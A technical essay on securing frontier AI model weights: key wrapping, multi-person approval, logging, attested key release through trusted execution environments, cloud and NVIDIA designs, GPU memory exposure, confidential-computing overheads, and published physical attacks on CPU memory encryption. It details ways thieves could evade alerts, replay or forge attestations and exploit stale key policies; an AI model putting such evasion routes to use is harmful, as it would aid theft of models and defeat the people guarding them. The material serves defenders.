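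A network rule blocks a thief who uses a stolen credential from outside the allowed network, but not one who has broken into the production server, because those requests come from inside it. The developer can reduce the damage by dividing the model. If ten groups of servers each hold a tenth of the weights, each group's credential needs to unwrap only its own data keys, so a thief needs all ten credentials to get the whole model.

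Employees' access to weights also needs limits. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach of giving people access only if they need it and only for as long as they need it. A dedicated team monitors who has access and how they use it. According to the paper, attackers or insiders can get around some of these traditional measures, and encrypting weights during use could provide a further defense.

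An unrestricted administrator can read the storage bucket, change the key's policy to allow decryption, fetch the data key and then try to switch off the logs. Separating duties prevents any single account from doing all of this. One team manages the wrapping keys but cannot read the stored files, another manages storage but cannot decrypt, and a third controls the logs. AWS has a command that returns a new data key only in wrapped form, so staff can prepare keys for a later job without seeing them.

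Two people who collude can defeat this separation of roles, and in a young company the same few engineers may hold all the roles anyway. Most companies also keep an emergency account with full permissions in case a mistake locks everybody out. That account needs at least as much protection as the wrapping key.

### Approval by several people

A stricter rule requires several people to approve a sensitive action. At SL3, RAND asks for this each time somebody makes a full copy of the weights, and the approvers must include a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. No more than 20 people should be able to make copies. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, for instance with a command that forces a change through.

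Key management systems often require approval from any *m* of *n* named officers. Suppose that five people hold approval credentials and that any three can authorize a change. If a thief has a probability *p* of compromising each officer, independently of the others, the chance of compromising at least three is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

With *p* at 5 percent, this comes to about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single administrator. The rule also has to work when people are on vacation. If each officer is unreachable 10 percent of the time, fewer than three will be available about 0.9 percent of the time. A rule requiring all five would fail 41 percent of the time.

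The protection is weaker than the formula implies because real officers are not independent. They often use the same type of laptop and the same approval software, and a flaw in either could give a thief all five approvals. Officers who approve dozens of requests a week may also stop reading them.

A company cannot require three people to approve every decryption, because servers crash at night and new ones start whenever demand rises, and the production system must fetch data keys without waiting for anybody. Approval is better suited to rarer actions, such as changing a key's policy, exporting a copy of the weights or deleting a key. An administrator acting alone needs at least one of these actions to steal the model, but requiring approval for them doesn't stop a thief with a stolen service credential, because the production server already has permission to decrypt.

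### Logs and alerts

AWS logs requests to its Key Management Service (KMS), including those that its other services make for a customer. The entry for each decryption request records which account made it and when. The log does not record what the caller did with the data key, and using that key to decrypt a stolen file elsewhere creates no entry.

RAND asks for a record of who accessed the weights even at SL1. At SL2 the company must store its records where nobody can edit them, which matters most against administrators, who could otherwise erase their own traces. SL3 adds automatic detection of unusual activity and regular checks by staff. It also requires the company to tell employees that it monitors access to the weights, in the hope of deterring misuse.

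A common alert triggers when an account makes an unusual number of decryption requests. This can catch a thief who has to decrypt thousands of customer records one at a time, but it works poorly for model weights. If a model has 30 data keys and 100 servers each load the full model once in a day, they make 3,000 requests, and a thief's 30 would add only 1 percent. If the whole checkpoint has one data key, the thief needs only one request.

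Comparing each request with the company's deployment records is more useful. Every request should match a server that was due to start, and any that does not deserves immediate investigation. An intruder already on a production server can avoid even this check by waiting for the server to fetch the key and then copying it from memory.

RAND's SL3 also includes decoys, or honeypots. A developer could store a fake checkpoint with a tempting name and its own wrapping key. No legitimate program would need that key, so a single request to use it would justify an alarm.

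Even a good alert arrives after the data key has been released. If the thief still has to download the encrypted weights, the company has minutes to hours to cut the connection, depending on the connection's speed, but if the thief copied them beforehand, it is too late. To gain time, RAND's SL3 requires a security review before any sensitive action, even if this causes a significant delay. An employee who wants to export a checkpoint can wait for a review, but a production server that has just crashed can't, so the developer has to decide in advance which machines may receive the key.

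## Releasing a key only to a verified machine

With *attested key release*, the key service sends a data key only after the server supplies signed evidence of its hardware and the software it is running. A stolen login for a production server is therefore no longer enough to get the key.

The evidence for verifying a machine comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. Engineers often call a small TEE that runs one program an enclave, and one that holds a whole virtual machine a confidential VM. The processor can sign an *attestation*, a statement that identifies the chip and the software that started inside the TEE. The chip's maker certifies the signing key, so another computer can check that the statement came from a genuine chip.

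### The exchange, message by message

Suppose that a new server is about to run a model. It has already downloaded the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, which are useless by themselves. The exchange then goes roughly like this:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware *measures* the software in it by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one byte of the software changes.
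2. The server asks for the key and receives a *challenge*, a random number that is valid only once.
3. The program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair, here called the *transport key*, and keeps the private half in protected memory.
4. The CPU signs evidence containing the measurement, details of its firmware, and a hash of the challenge and the public half of the transport key. The GPU signs a report on its own state.
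5. A verifier checks the signatures and certificates, looks for revoked ones, confirms that the evidence contains the current challenge, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the HSM unwraps the data key, and the key service encrypts it with the public transport key.
7. The program in the TEE recovers the data key with the private half and decrypts the weights.

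The challenge prevents a thief from reusing evidence recorded earlier. The transport key prevents a relay attack, in which a thief passes the challenge to a genuine server, collects its valid evidence and hands that to the key service. The thief would get the data key if the service sent it back over the same connection without further protection. Instead, the service encrypts the data key with the transport key covered by the evidence, so only the genuine server can decrypt it.

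*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) sets out this binding in detail. In its design, the owner of an adapter (a small file of changes to a model's weights) sends the adapter's key to a confidential VM on an Intel processor. Intel's evidence has 64 bytes free for the software's own data, and the server fills them with

*d* = SHA512(*c*), where *c* = Canon(*p*, *n*, *K*ₜₗₛ, *s*, *ρ*, *w*, *H*(*L*)).

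Here *p* is the protocol version, *n* the 32-byte challenge, *K*ₜₗₛ the public key of the server's encrypted connection, *s* the session number, *ρ* the role of the party asking (client or adapter owner), *w* the workload's name, and *H*(*L*) a hash of the log of what the machine loaded. *Canon* puts these values in one fixed format so both sides compute the same hash. SHA-512 produces exactly 64 bytes. In this version the connection's key serves as the transport key, and the owner sends the adapter's key over that connection.

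The owner releases the key only if four conditions all hold:

| Condition | What it establishes | What a thief could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| CryptoValid | The evidence has a genuine signature | Invent evidence |
| PlatformAllowed | The policy accepts this chip and its configuration | Use a genuine chip with a known flaw |
| ApplicationAllowed | The policy accepts the measured software | Run a weight-copying program in a genuine TEE |
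| BindingMatches | The evidence belongs to this challenge, connection and session | Replay or relay another machine's evidence |

The CPU's measurement does not cover the GPU, where most of a large model's computation runs. NVIDIA's recent GPUs can extend the protected area, with some loss of speed. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts its connections to the CPU and to other GPUs. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together, because the GPU depends on the CPU's TEE to establish trust and manage the data that passes between them.

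Designs differ in how they join the CPU's evidence with the GPU's. NVIDIA's procedure ties both to the same challenge. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) puts the GPU's report inside the data that the CPU signs, so that nobody can pair a good CPU with a report from another GPU. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) has the measured software check the GPU and start the model only if the check succeeds. Outsiders then have to examine only the CPU evidence, but a bug in the GPU check could expose the weights without changing anything that outsiders see.

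### Dividing the work between the HSM, verifier and key broker

An HSM is poorly suited to checking attestations because their formats differ between chip makers and the list of acceptable firmware changes with every security update. A *verifier* usually checks them on an ordinary server. A *key broker* then applies the developer's release policy and has the HSM unwrap the data key.

One key release may involve several companies. Intel sells a verification service that forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies NVIDIA's findings into a signed token. The broker in *Decentralized Compute* sends its evidence to Intel's service, then compares the measurements with values it recorded in advance. Fortanix (2025), a data-security company, sells a verifier and a key manager together and advertises "HSM-gated key release."

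Besides guarding the wrapping key, the HSM can keep the plaintext data key out of the broker's memory by encrypting it directly to the transport key. If the HSM instead returns the data key to the broker in plaintext, an intruder who can read the broker's memory can collect every data key that passes through. Neither arrangement stops an intruder who controls the broker's decisions, because that intruder can ask the HSM to encrypt the data key to the intruder's own transport key.

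The exchange does not require an HSM, because a broker can keep its keys in ordinary software. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers servers managed with Kubernetes, lets the operator decide whether to use an external key management system. A buyer therefore has to ask where the wrapping keys are kept, even if the product includes attestation.

### Azure, AWS and Google

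The three largest cloud providers all connect attestation to their key services, but they release different things.

| Service | Who checks the evidence | What the key service releases | How it reaches the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure secure key release | Microsoft's attestation service | A whole key that its owner marked as exportable | Encrypted to a public key from the attested machine |
| AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves | The KMS itself | A data key, while the wrapping key stays in the HSM | Encrypted to a public key from the enclave |
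| Google Confidential Space with Cloud KMS | Google's attestation service | A data key, while the wrapping key stays in the key service | Over an encrypted connection, to a program with a valid access token |

In Azure, a customer can keep the key in Managed HSM, a single-tenant service, and attach a policy that names a trusted attestation service and the facts its token must contain. A successful release sends the key outside the HSM. If it is a wrapping key, the receiving software can then unwrap every data key that depends on it, and Azure can't refuse or log those operations. This is another reason to use a separate wrapping key for each model. The owner can make the policy permanent so that an intruder can't loosen it, but if a permanent policy lists exact measurements, the developer needs a new key whenever the software changes.

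AWS lets customers make a key's policy require specific measurements. A Nitro Enclave has no network connection of its own, so its requests pass through the machine that hosts it. That machine cannot read the reply, because the KMS encrypts the data key so that only the enclave can decrypt it. Debugging mode would let the host watch the enclave, but an enclave started in that mode reports all-zero measurements and fails any policy that requires the real ones. A Nitro Enclave gets processor cores and memory from its host but no GPU, which is a drawback for large models. AWS has since extended similar conditions to whole virtual machines, including some with GPUs.

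Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's program in a locked-down confidential VM. For confidential VMs generally, Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes a checking service that customers can use instead of writing their own verifier, "if your trust model allows it." The service returns a token describing the machine, which customers compare with their own policy. In Confidential Space, the program exchanges its token for a temporary credential that gives it access to the key service. A thief who copied this credential through a flaw in the program could request data keys from another machine until the credential expired, unless other access rules prevented this.

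In each of these services, the provider typically supplies the machine, checks the evidence and runs the key service. This arrangement protects a developer against stolen logins and other customers, but much less against the provider itself or someone who has broken into the provider's central systems.

### NVIDIA's design for customers' own machines

Attestation matters even more when the model runs in a building the developer does not control. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run a proprietary model on their own servers while the developer keeps control of the weights. The developer builds and signs the virtual machine's software, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The customer supplies the servers and decides which data go in.

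NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* follows the exchange described above. The verifier rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features, revoked certificates, and a GPU in an unapproved state. A broker confirms the requester's identity and the verifier's result before it sends the model key into the confidential VM. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses one Fortanix product for the checking and another to store and release keys. It also says the model's developer should control the key policy when the aim is to protect the model.

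Fortanix validated this setup on servers with eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs, which together have about 760 gibibytes of memory. That would hold roughly 400 billion weights at two bytes each, leaving no memory for users' requests. A two-terabyte model would have to be heavily compressed or spread over several servers. NVIDIA also lists its larger data-center systems as supported hardware.

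The customer's administrators should not be able to read the weights with their normal tools, even though they control the host machine, its storage and its network. They can still turn the server off or refuse to start it. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes several other dangers, including flaws in the software that runs the model, a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service, and physical attack. Excluding physical attack is awkward in a design for customers' premises, because the customer is most able to open the server and is also the party the encryption is supposed to keep out.

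### Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design

The white paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes a reference design. It assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

The TEE runs a general-purpose loader that fetches the encrypted weights and the data key, decrypts the model and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy of its file could extract them. The same loader can serve many models, so its measurement does not have to change with each new one. It communicates only through a narrow channel to the host, and it must use the weights only to run the model.

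The paper compares three places for the key management service:

- **In the cloud provider's own service.** This is the most convenient choice, since the service may already understand the provider's attestations. However, an intruder with the developer's administrator account can still edit the key's policy, and the provider can potentially bypass it.
- **On a machine that the developer runs.** An intruder in the cloud account can no longer edit the policy. The developer has to protect the keys, secure a connection over an outside network and write software that checks attestations correctly, all of which are hard.
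- **Inside the TEE that runs the model.** The key never leaves protected memory. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, though, so the developer may have to keep one running all the time to preserve the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key to stay inside the TEE. On that reading, renting an HSM and releasing its keys to verified machines would not satisfy either level. But a key that exists only in one TEE's memory disappears when the machine loses power, and any backup kept elsewhere needs its own protection.

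For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when an approved server needs to load the weights. This gives a thief fewer chances to request the key, and any attempt outside the planned times should stand out. The approach suits a model that runs on a few stable servers better than a popular product whose servers start and stop all day.

The design also requires the developer, the cloud provider and the customers to trust the loader. Each can inspect its source code, but whoever compiles the code could add something to the finished program. The paper's preferred remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and check that they get identical files. Every later step must also be reproducible, including packaging the program with its libraries, because the attestation covers the final package.

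### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released an open specification called the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. It covers the same situation as NVIDIA's architecture but is meant to give developers a common way to write release conditions. The manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's developer and a *custodian*, who runs the key-release service, both sign it.

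The broker records in advance which manifest it will accept. Otherwise a thief could write a new policy, sign it with some other key and present it with the request. The rest of the exchange follows the usual pattern, with a single-use challenge, CPU evidence, GPU evidence if the policy asks for it, and a model key encrypted to the requesting workload.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) distinguishes between what OPAQUE says it ran and what the public can try. OPAQUE says it carried out the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help detect tampering in the build process, but they do not show that the code is secure.

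The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, using artificial evidence and a placeholder key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes running it twice, without loading a model or running a TEE. The broker released the key when the request contained an approved measurement and refused when Siddique changed the measurement.

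The 91 conformance tests are similarly limited, because they use made-up root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Pogorelec reports that all 91 pass, across four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, what happens to a key after release, and models derived from other models. Passing them is good evidence that a program follows the specification's logic. Before sending a valuable model to a customer, a developer still needs to test the actual servers, including whether they reject a modified program or a GPU outside confidential mode.

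Unlike a simple release, the manifest requires the workload to renew its permission at set intervals. If the workload fails to renew, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. Siddique notes that a state change in the Python code doesn't prove that a production system has erased a key from memory.

### Where release policies fail

**A key policy that is out of date or too broad can release the key to vulnerable software.** Suppose the developer finds a vulnerability in version 5 of its model server and releases version 6. If the key policy still lists version 5, an intruder can start the old version in a genuine TEE, receive the data key and exploit the vulnerability, even though the evidence is accurate and the verifier works as designed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave."

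Quickly removing old approvals conflicts with keeping the service running. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to record new measurements when they update the measured software, and to keep the earlier values in case they have to roll back. That is sensible after an ordinary software fault. After a security fix, however, an intruder would benefit if the earlier value were still approved, so the developer should remove it from the active policy but keep it in its records.

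Firmware and driver updates can also change the evidence, so a large company may have several valid combinations of versions at any time. An administrator might approve every program signed by the company to avoid updating the list of approved programs, but this also approves every old version and internal testing tool with the same signature.

A measurement can also cover less than the developer assumes. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in the company's own system, where many programs share one confidential VM. The hardware measures the VM when it starts, before anyone knows which programs will run there. Two programs on the same VM therefore had identical attestations, and a policy based on those alone would have let either fetch the other's secrets. The company had to add a separate identity for each program.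 Its system now withholds the key even from an approved program if it was started with different settings, which matters because one changed setting could make a model server write its weights to disk.

An intruder who controls the verifier can approve any machine, and one who can edit the key-release policy can add a new measurement or remove the attestation requirement. Policy changes therefore still need approval from several people.

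A developer can also avoid relying on one verifier. *C8s* (2026) describes a mode of Confidential AI's system in which the broker makes its own checks and then forwards the evidence to a service run by the secret's owner. That service checks the evidence again, using the chip maker's certificates, and encrypts the secret to the program's public key. An intruder who has taken over only the broker cannot read the secret or approve a false machine. But the owner's service has to be available whenever a server starts, and it is another system to defend. A second verifier also does not help if a thief has extracted a signing key from a genuine chip, since both verifiers would accept the forged evidence.

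**Approved software that leaks.** An attestation shows which program started, but not whether the program is safe. Siddique gives the example of an approved program with a function that exports the weights, which it can still do after the verifier accepts it. Accidental flaws are probably a more common danger, because a model server contains a lot of code, including an operating system and machine-learning libraries. An intruder who controls the host can send malformed replies to the software in the TEE to try to trigger a bug in the code that handles network connections or the key service's messages.

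Repeating the attestation may not reveal that an intruder has taken over the program since launch, because the evidence usually describes the software as it was at launch. If the intruder changed nothing the hardware measured, a new attestation contains the same approved values and a valid answer to the new challenge. Keeping the program small, removing unused libraries and blocking most outgoing traffic are all more useful against this attack than checking the launch measurement more often.

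A developer who learns of a flaw can remove an approval at once, and NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists an emergency shutdown of key release as an event to plan for. Either step stops new servers from getting the key but does not affect data keys already delivered.

Periodic renewal shortens this delay for software that follows the rules. In *Decentralized Compute*, each machine repeats its attestation about every 72 minutes. If the service removed an approval just after a check, the machine could run for about another 72 minutes before failing the next one. In that time, an intruder could copy out 5.4 terabytes over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, which is more than two full copies of a two-terabyte model. An intruder who has copied the 32-byte data key needs less time and can ignore a command to erase it.

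Revocation can also take effect late if the verifier's information is out of date. Servers without an internet connection need a local copy of the chip makers' reference data and lists of revoked certificates. A customer who controls that copy could withhold updates and keep passing off a chip with a known flaw as acceptable. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring recently signed lists and refusing to release the key once the lists expire, but then a missed update can leave a legitimate server unable to start.

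## What remains exposed while a model runs

Once a server has the data key, it decrypts the weights and loads them into its GPUs. The HSM can no longer protect that copy, which may stay in GPU memory for weeks while the model answers requests. How easily a thief can read the copy depends on the GPU's generation and which part of the server the thief can reach.

### From host memory to the GPUs

The CPU decrypts the weights in the server's main memory (host memory) and sends them to the GPU's own memory over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server. A large model needs several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On an ordinary server the weights are plaintext the whole way, and an administrator of the host can copy them with normal software. Confidential computing protects some parts of this path better than others:

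| Where the data are | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Host memory | Plaintext | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plaintext | Blocked to outsiders, but plaintext on the H100 and almost certainly on the B200 |
| NVLink | Plaintext | Plaintext on Hopper GPUs, encrypted on Blackwell and Rubin |
| Inside the CPU and GPU chips | Plaintext | Plaintext, behind hardware isolation |

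The CPU prevents other devices, including the GPU, from reading a confidential VM's memory. NVIDIA's driver therefore encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it from there and decrypts it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that anyone on the host can read the buffer but will find only encrypted data. Someone who attaches a recording device to the PCIe connection will also capture only encrypted data.

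The driver also encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that the bookkeeping data for the command queue remain readable. An observer can learn from them where the driver keeps its messages, but they do not contain the weights.

In confidential mode the GPU also disables its debugging port and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing. Technicians who manage the server remotely can see only the GPU's general health. When the GPU resets, it locks its memory until the firmware has erased it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes this as a defense against cold-boot attacks.

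The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and its successor, Blackwell, differ mainly in how they protect NVLink, the connection between GPUs. To improve performance, NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted in Hopper's confidential mode for eight GPUs. When a model is answering requests, this traffic consists mostly of intermediate results, so a tap would expose users' data more than the weights. The weights are at greater risk during training, because some ways of dividing the work send them between GPUs.

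A frontier model may also need more than one server. Eight B200s, a common Blackwell configuration, have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, too little for a two-terabyte model unless the developer compresses it. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that NVIDIA's protection does not encrypt the network between servers, and that one unprotected machine undermines the protection of the whole group. The developer has to encrypt that traffic separately. NVIDIA's newest generation, Rubin, reduces this problem. According to NVIDIA, one rack forms a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. At 288 GB per GPU, the rack has about 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for ten copies of a two-terabyte model.

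### Plaintext in GPU memory

Two 2026 papers disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that the weights are stored there as plaintext and that access controls determine who can read them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as "encrypted and integrity-protected" in GPU memory, but it measured speed and did not test any security property. NVIDIA's documents support Jain and colleagues' account for the H100 and, less directly, for the B200.

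NVIDIA states that the H100 runs plaintext code on plaintext data and does not encrypt its memory. The memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA considers HBM safe from everyday physical attack tools because its wires are inside the package. A hardware firewall stops the host and other GPUs from reading it.

In its Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA apparently encrypts memory traffic where the wires are exposed and relies on the GPU package to protect it elsewhere. The best evidence is in its release notes, where NVIDIA (2025) says that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips, but does not mention memory encryption in the otherwise similar entry for the B200. The RTX PRO 6000's memory chips are mounted separately on the circuit board, where someone could tap the wires, while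 the B200 uses HBM, which is inside the GPU package.

In an NVIDIA document, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories," but this is poor evidence that the B200 encrypts its GPU memory. Nertney had already used nearly the same sentence about the H100, whose memory NVIDIA says is unencrypted.

NVIDIA is less specific about Rubin. It says that Rubin protects GPU memory, and VentureBeat reports that Rubin "encrypts every bus," but neither statement establishes that the contents of HBM are encrypted. Encryption hardware would have to keep up with the memory's peak speed, which NVIDIA gives as 22 terabytes a second. A developer should assume that the weights are plaintext in Rubin's memory unless NVIDIA says otherwise.

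Plaintext weights in HBM are hard to steal. A thief would have to probe inside the chip package or find a flaw, for example in the GPU's firmware, that lets them bypass the firewall. However, one successful read would yield usable weights without a key.

### What confidential computing costs on Blackwell

Confidential computing is only practical if it does not slow the model much. The Blackwell benchmark, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential AI, measured the slowdown on one server with an Intel Xeon 6767P and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with confidential computing on and off, using the same disks, model files and GPUs. Their tests covered models from under 1 billion to 397 billion weights and two popular programs for serving models, SGLang and vLLM.

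| Workload | Loss with confidential computing |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion weights) | 1.7–2.8% of throughput |
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34–39% of throughput |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, modified SGLang, ten request sizes | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% of throughput |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights), long answers | 1.5% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | 2.8–3.6% of throughput |
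| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | 14.4% of throughput |
| Eight GPUs, training at 16-bit precision | 11–13% more time per step |
| Eight GPUs, training at 8-bit precision | 24% more time per step |

With confidential computing on, the GPU's arithmetic was almost as fast, and the server did not use more power. Most of the slowdown came from communication, including the commands that the CPU sends to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing and 3.45 without. In a synthetic test that sent 181 commands for every step of text generation, a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. Recording the commands once and replaying them as a single bundle cut the step to 2.59 milliseconds, compared with 2.50 without confidential computing.

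Asad and Grunseid estimate the slowdown as the number of commands times 12 microseconds. For the synthetic test, this formula predicts an extra 2.2 milliseconds, only about 60 percent of the measured 3.7 milliseconds. They call 12 microseconds a minimum, and measured about 31 microseconds when all eight GPUs were in confidential mode.

The largest slowdown, 39 percent, had a different cause. SGLang normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next, but confidential computing made the GPU wait for the copy to finish. With 64 simultaneous requests, Qwen3-8B's throughput fell from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805, and the GPU was busy 57 percent of the time instead of 74 percent.

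Moving the copying to a separate worker removed most of this delay. The time per token on a single GPU fell from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without confidential computing. The paper reports a remaining single-GPU loss of under 1 percent. That holds for the test that varied the number of simultaneous requests, but the median loss across the ten request sizes in the table was 1.2 percent. The earlier 39 percent loss and the later loss of under 1 percent are not directly comparable, because the throughput tests before and after the fix used different models.

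When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Encryption reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18 percent. The paper reports a 10 percent loss for two common patterns of group communication, but its own measurements work out to 16 and 13 percent.

The GPUs exchange the most data while reading a user's prompt, so the loss is largest when the answer is short. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4 percent for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1 percent for answers of 2,048 tokens. Five repeated runs of the longer case gave about 3 percent. The results differ because single runs varied by about two points either way.

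The throughput lost to encryption also depends on how the developer divides the model among GPUs. For MiniMax-M2.7, four GPUs delivered 94 percent of the throughput of eight, with about half the encryption loss. When the GPUs split the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, the loss grew from 9.0 to 14.5 percent as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For another model, in which each GPU ran that whole part, the loss fell from 11.1 to 1.9 percent.

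Loading the weights is slower too. One test copied data to the GPU at 3.5 GB a second instead of 51.6, and another reached about 10. At those speeds, filling a single B200's memory would take between 18 and 52 seconds, which matters little for a server that runs for weeks. The paper has no measurements of attestation time or of the slowdown in communication between servers. That slowdown could be considerable, because confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network card, so the data have to pass through both servers' CPUs.

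Confidential AI sells confidential computing, so it benefits from a low figure. NVIDIA has the same interest and got similar results on newer hardware. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* tested a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on B300 GPUs, using a version of SGLang with similar fixes. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and load, throughput fell by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 3.5 percent. Two of the 14 reached or exceeded the "up to 98%" performance that NVIDIA advertises. A reasonable planning figure for serving a large model is a loss of 3 to 5 percent if the software has the fixes. For training, the figure is at least 10 percent.

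### Scrambling the weights in GPU memory

CloakLM is an attempt to make plaintext weights harder to use after a thief has copied them from GPU memory. It does not encrypt anything. Programs normally load a model's layers in order and put each one in a continuous stretch of memory, so a raw copy of the memory is already arranged much like the model. CloakLM disrupts this arrangement in three ways:

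- It fills idle capacity on the PCIe connection with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy the memory through it.
- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters each layer across memory in 2 MB pages and can reshuffle the pages later.

The GPU keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as usual. A thief without the map has the pieces of the model but not their order.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S cards with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion weights. In the two models they checked, more than 90 percent of neighboring pages were also neighbors in physical memory in an ordinary setup, compared with fewer than 3 percent under CloakLM. The team then copied the GPU's memory using a published attack and tried to reassemble the model by testing possible page orders. They rebuilt 11 GB of Llama in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not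 rebuild 64 MB in that time with it. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

The researchers lacked the hardware for a second attack, which records PCIe traffic, so they only emulated it. Shuffling the layers reduced the accuracy of a small reconstructed image classifier from about 90 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing between its two categories. This is weak evidence about language models, which are far larger and have a different structure.

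CloakLM did not measurably slow text generation when it shuffled the pages only at the start or about once every 1,500 steps. Each shuffle took roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU. The dummy traffic slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. That would add about 37 minutes for a two-terabyte model loaded over one connection, and less if several GPUs loaded their parts at once.

The protection is probably much weaker than these tests suggest. The thief in the experiment tried to guess the whole page order at once, which is impractical because even 64 MB has 32 pages and about 10³⁵ possible orders. But each page contains about a million readable weights, and a patient thief could look for statistical patterns that show which pages belong together. GPUs also usually keep the page map in their own memory, so a complete copy of that memory might include the map. Jain and colleagues say that anyone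 who can read the map can defeat the method, and that they aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy. The method also assumes a trustworthy host, which confidential computing does not. CloakLM does not replace encryption, but it may be useful on GPUs with no confidential mode, or as a second layer on GPUs that have one.

### Physical attacks on the CPU's memory

The physical attacks published in 2025 targeted the CPU's side of the system. Host memory modules plug into sockets, so an attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and the motherboard. The CPU encrypts the data it sends to the modules, but on the attacked servers, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. This method is fast and needs no extra memory. However, it lets an observer see when a value repeats, and the CPU may not detect when someone puts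 back an old encrypted value.

Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, exploited the second weakness. Their interposer behaves normally while the server starts and passes its checks, then redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can capture and replay encrypted data. WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used repeated values to recover the key that an Intel processor uses to sign attestations. TEE.fail, by several of the same researchers, extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory.

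| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Target | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to install the interposer, and control of the host's software | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Plaintext from SGX enclaves; false attestations on AMD |
| WireTap | The same | Under $1,000, partly second-hand | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | An attestation key |
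| TEE.fail | The same | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys from Intel machines, and other secret keys from AMD ones |

SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Of the three attacks, TEE.fail is the most relevant to model weights, because NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on TDX or SEV-SNP, usually on servers with DDR5. None of the attacks read weights from a GPU's HBM, but TEE.fail showed that a stolen CPU key could make an unprotected machine look like a confidential one with an NVIDIA GPU.

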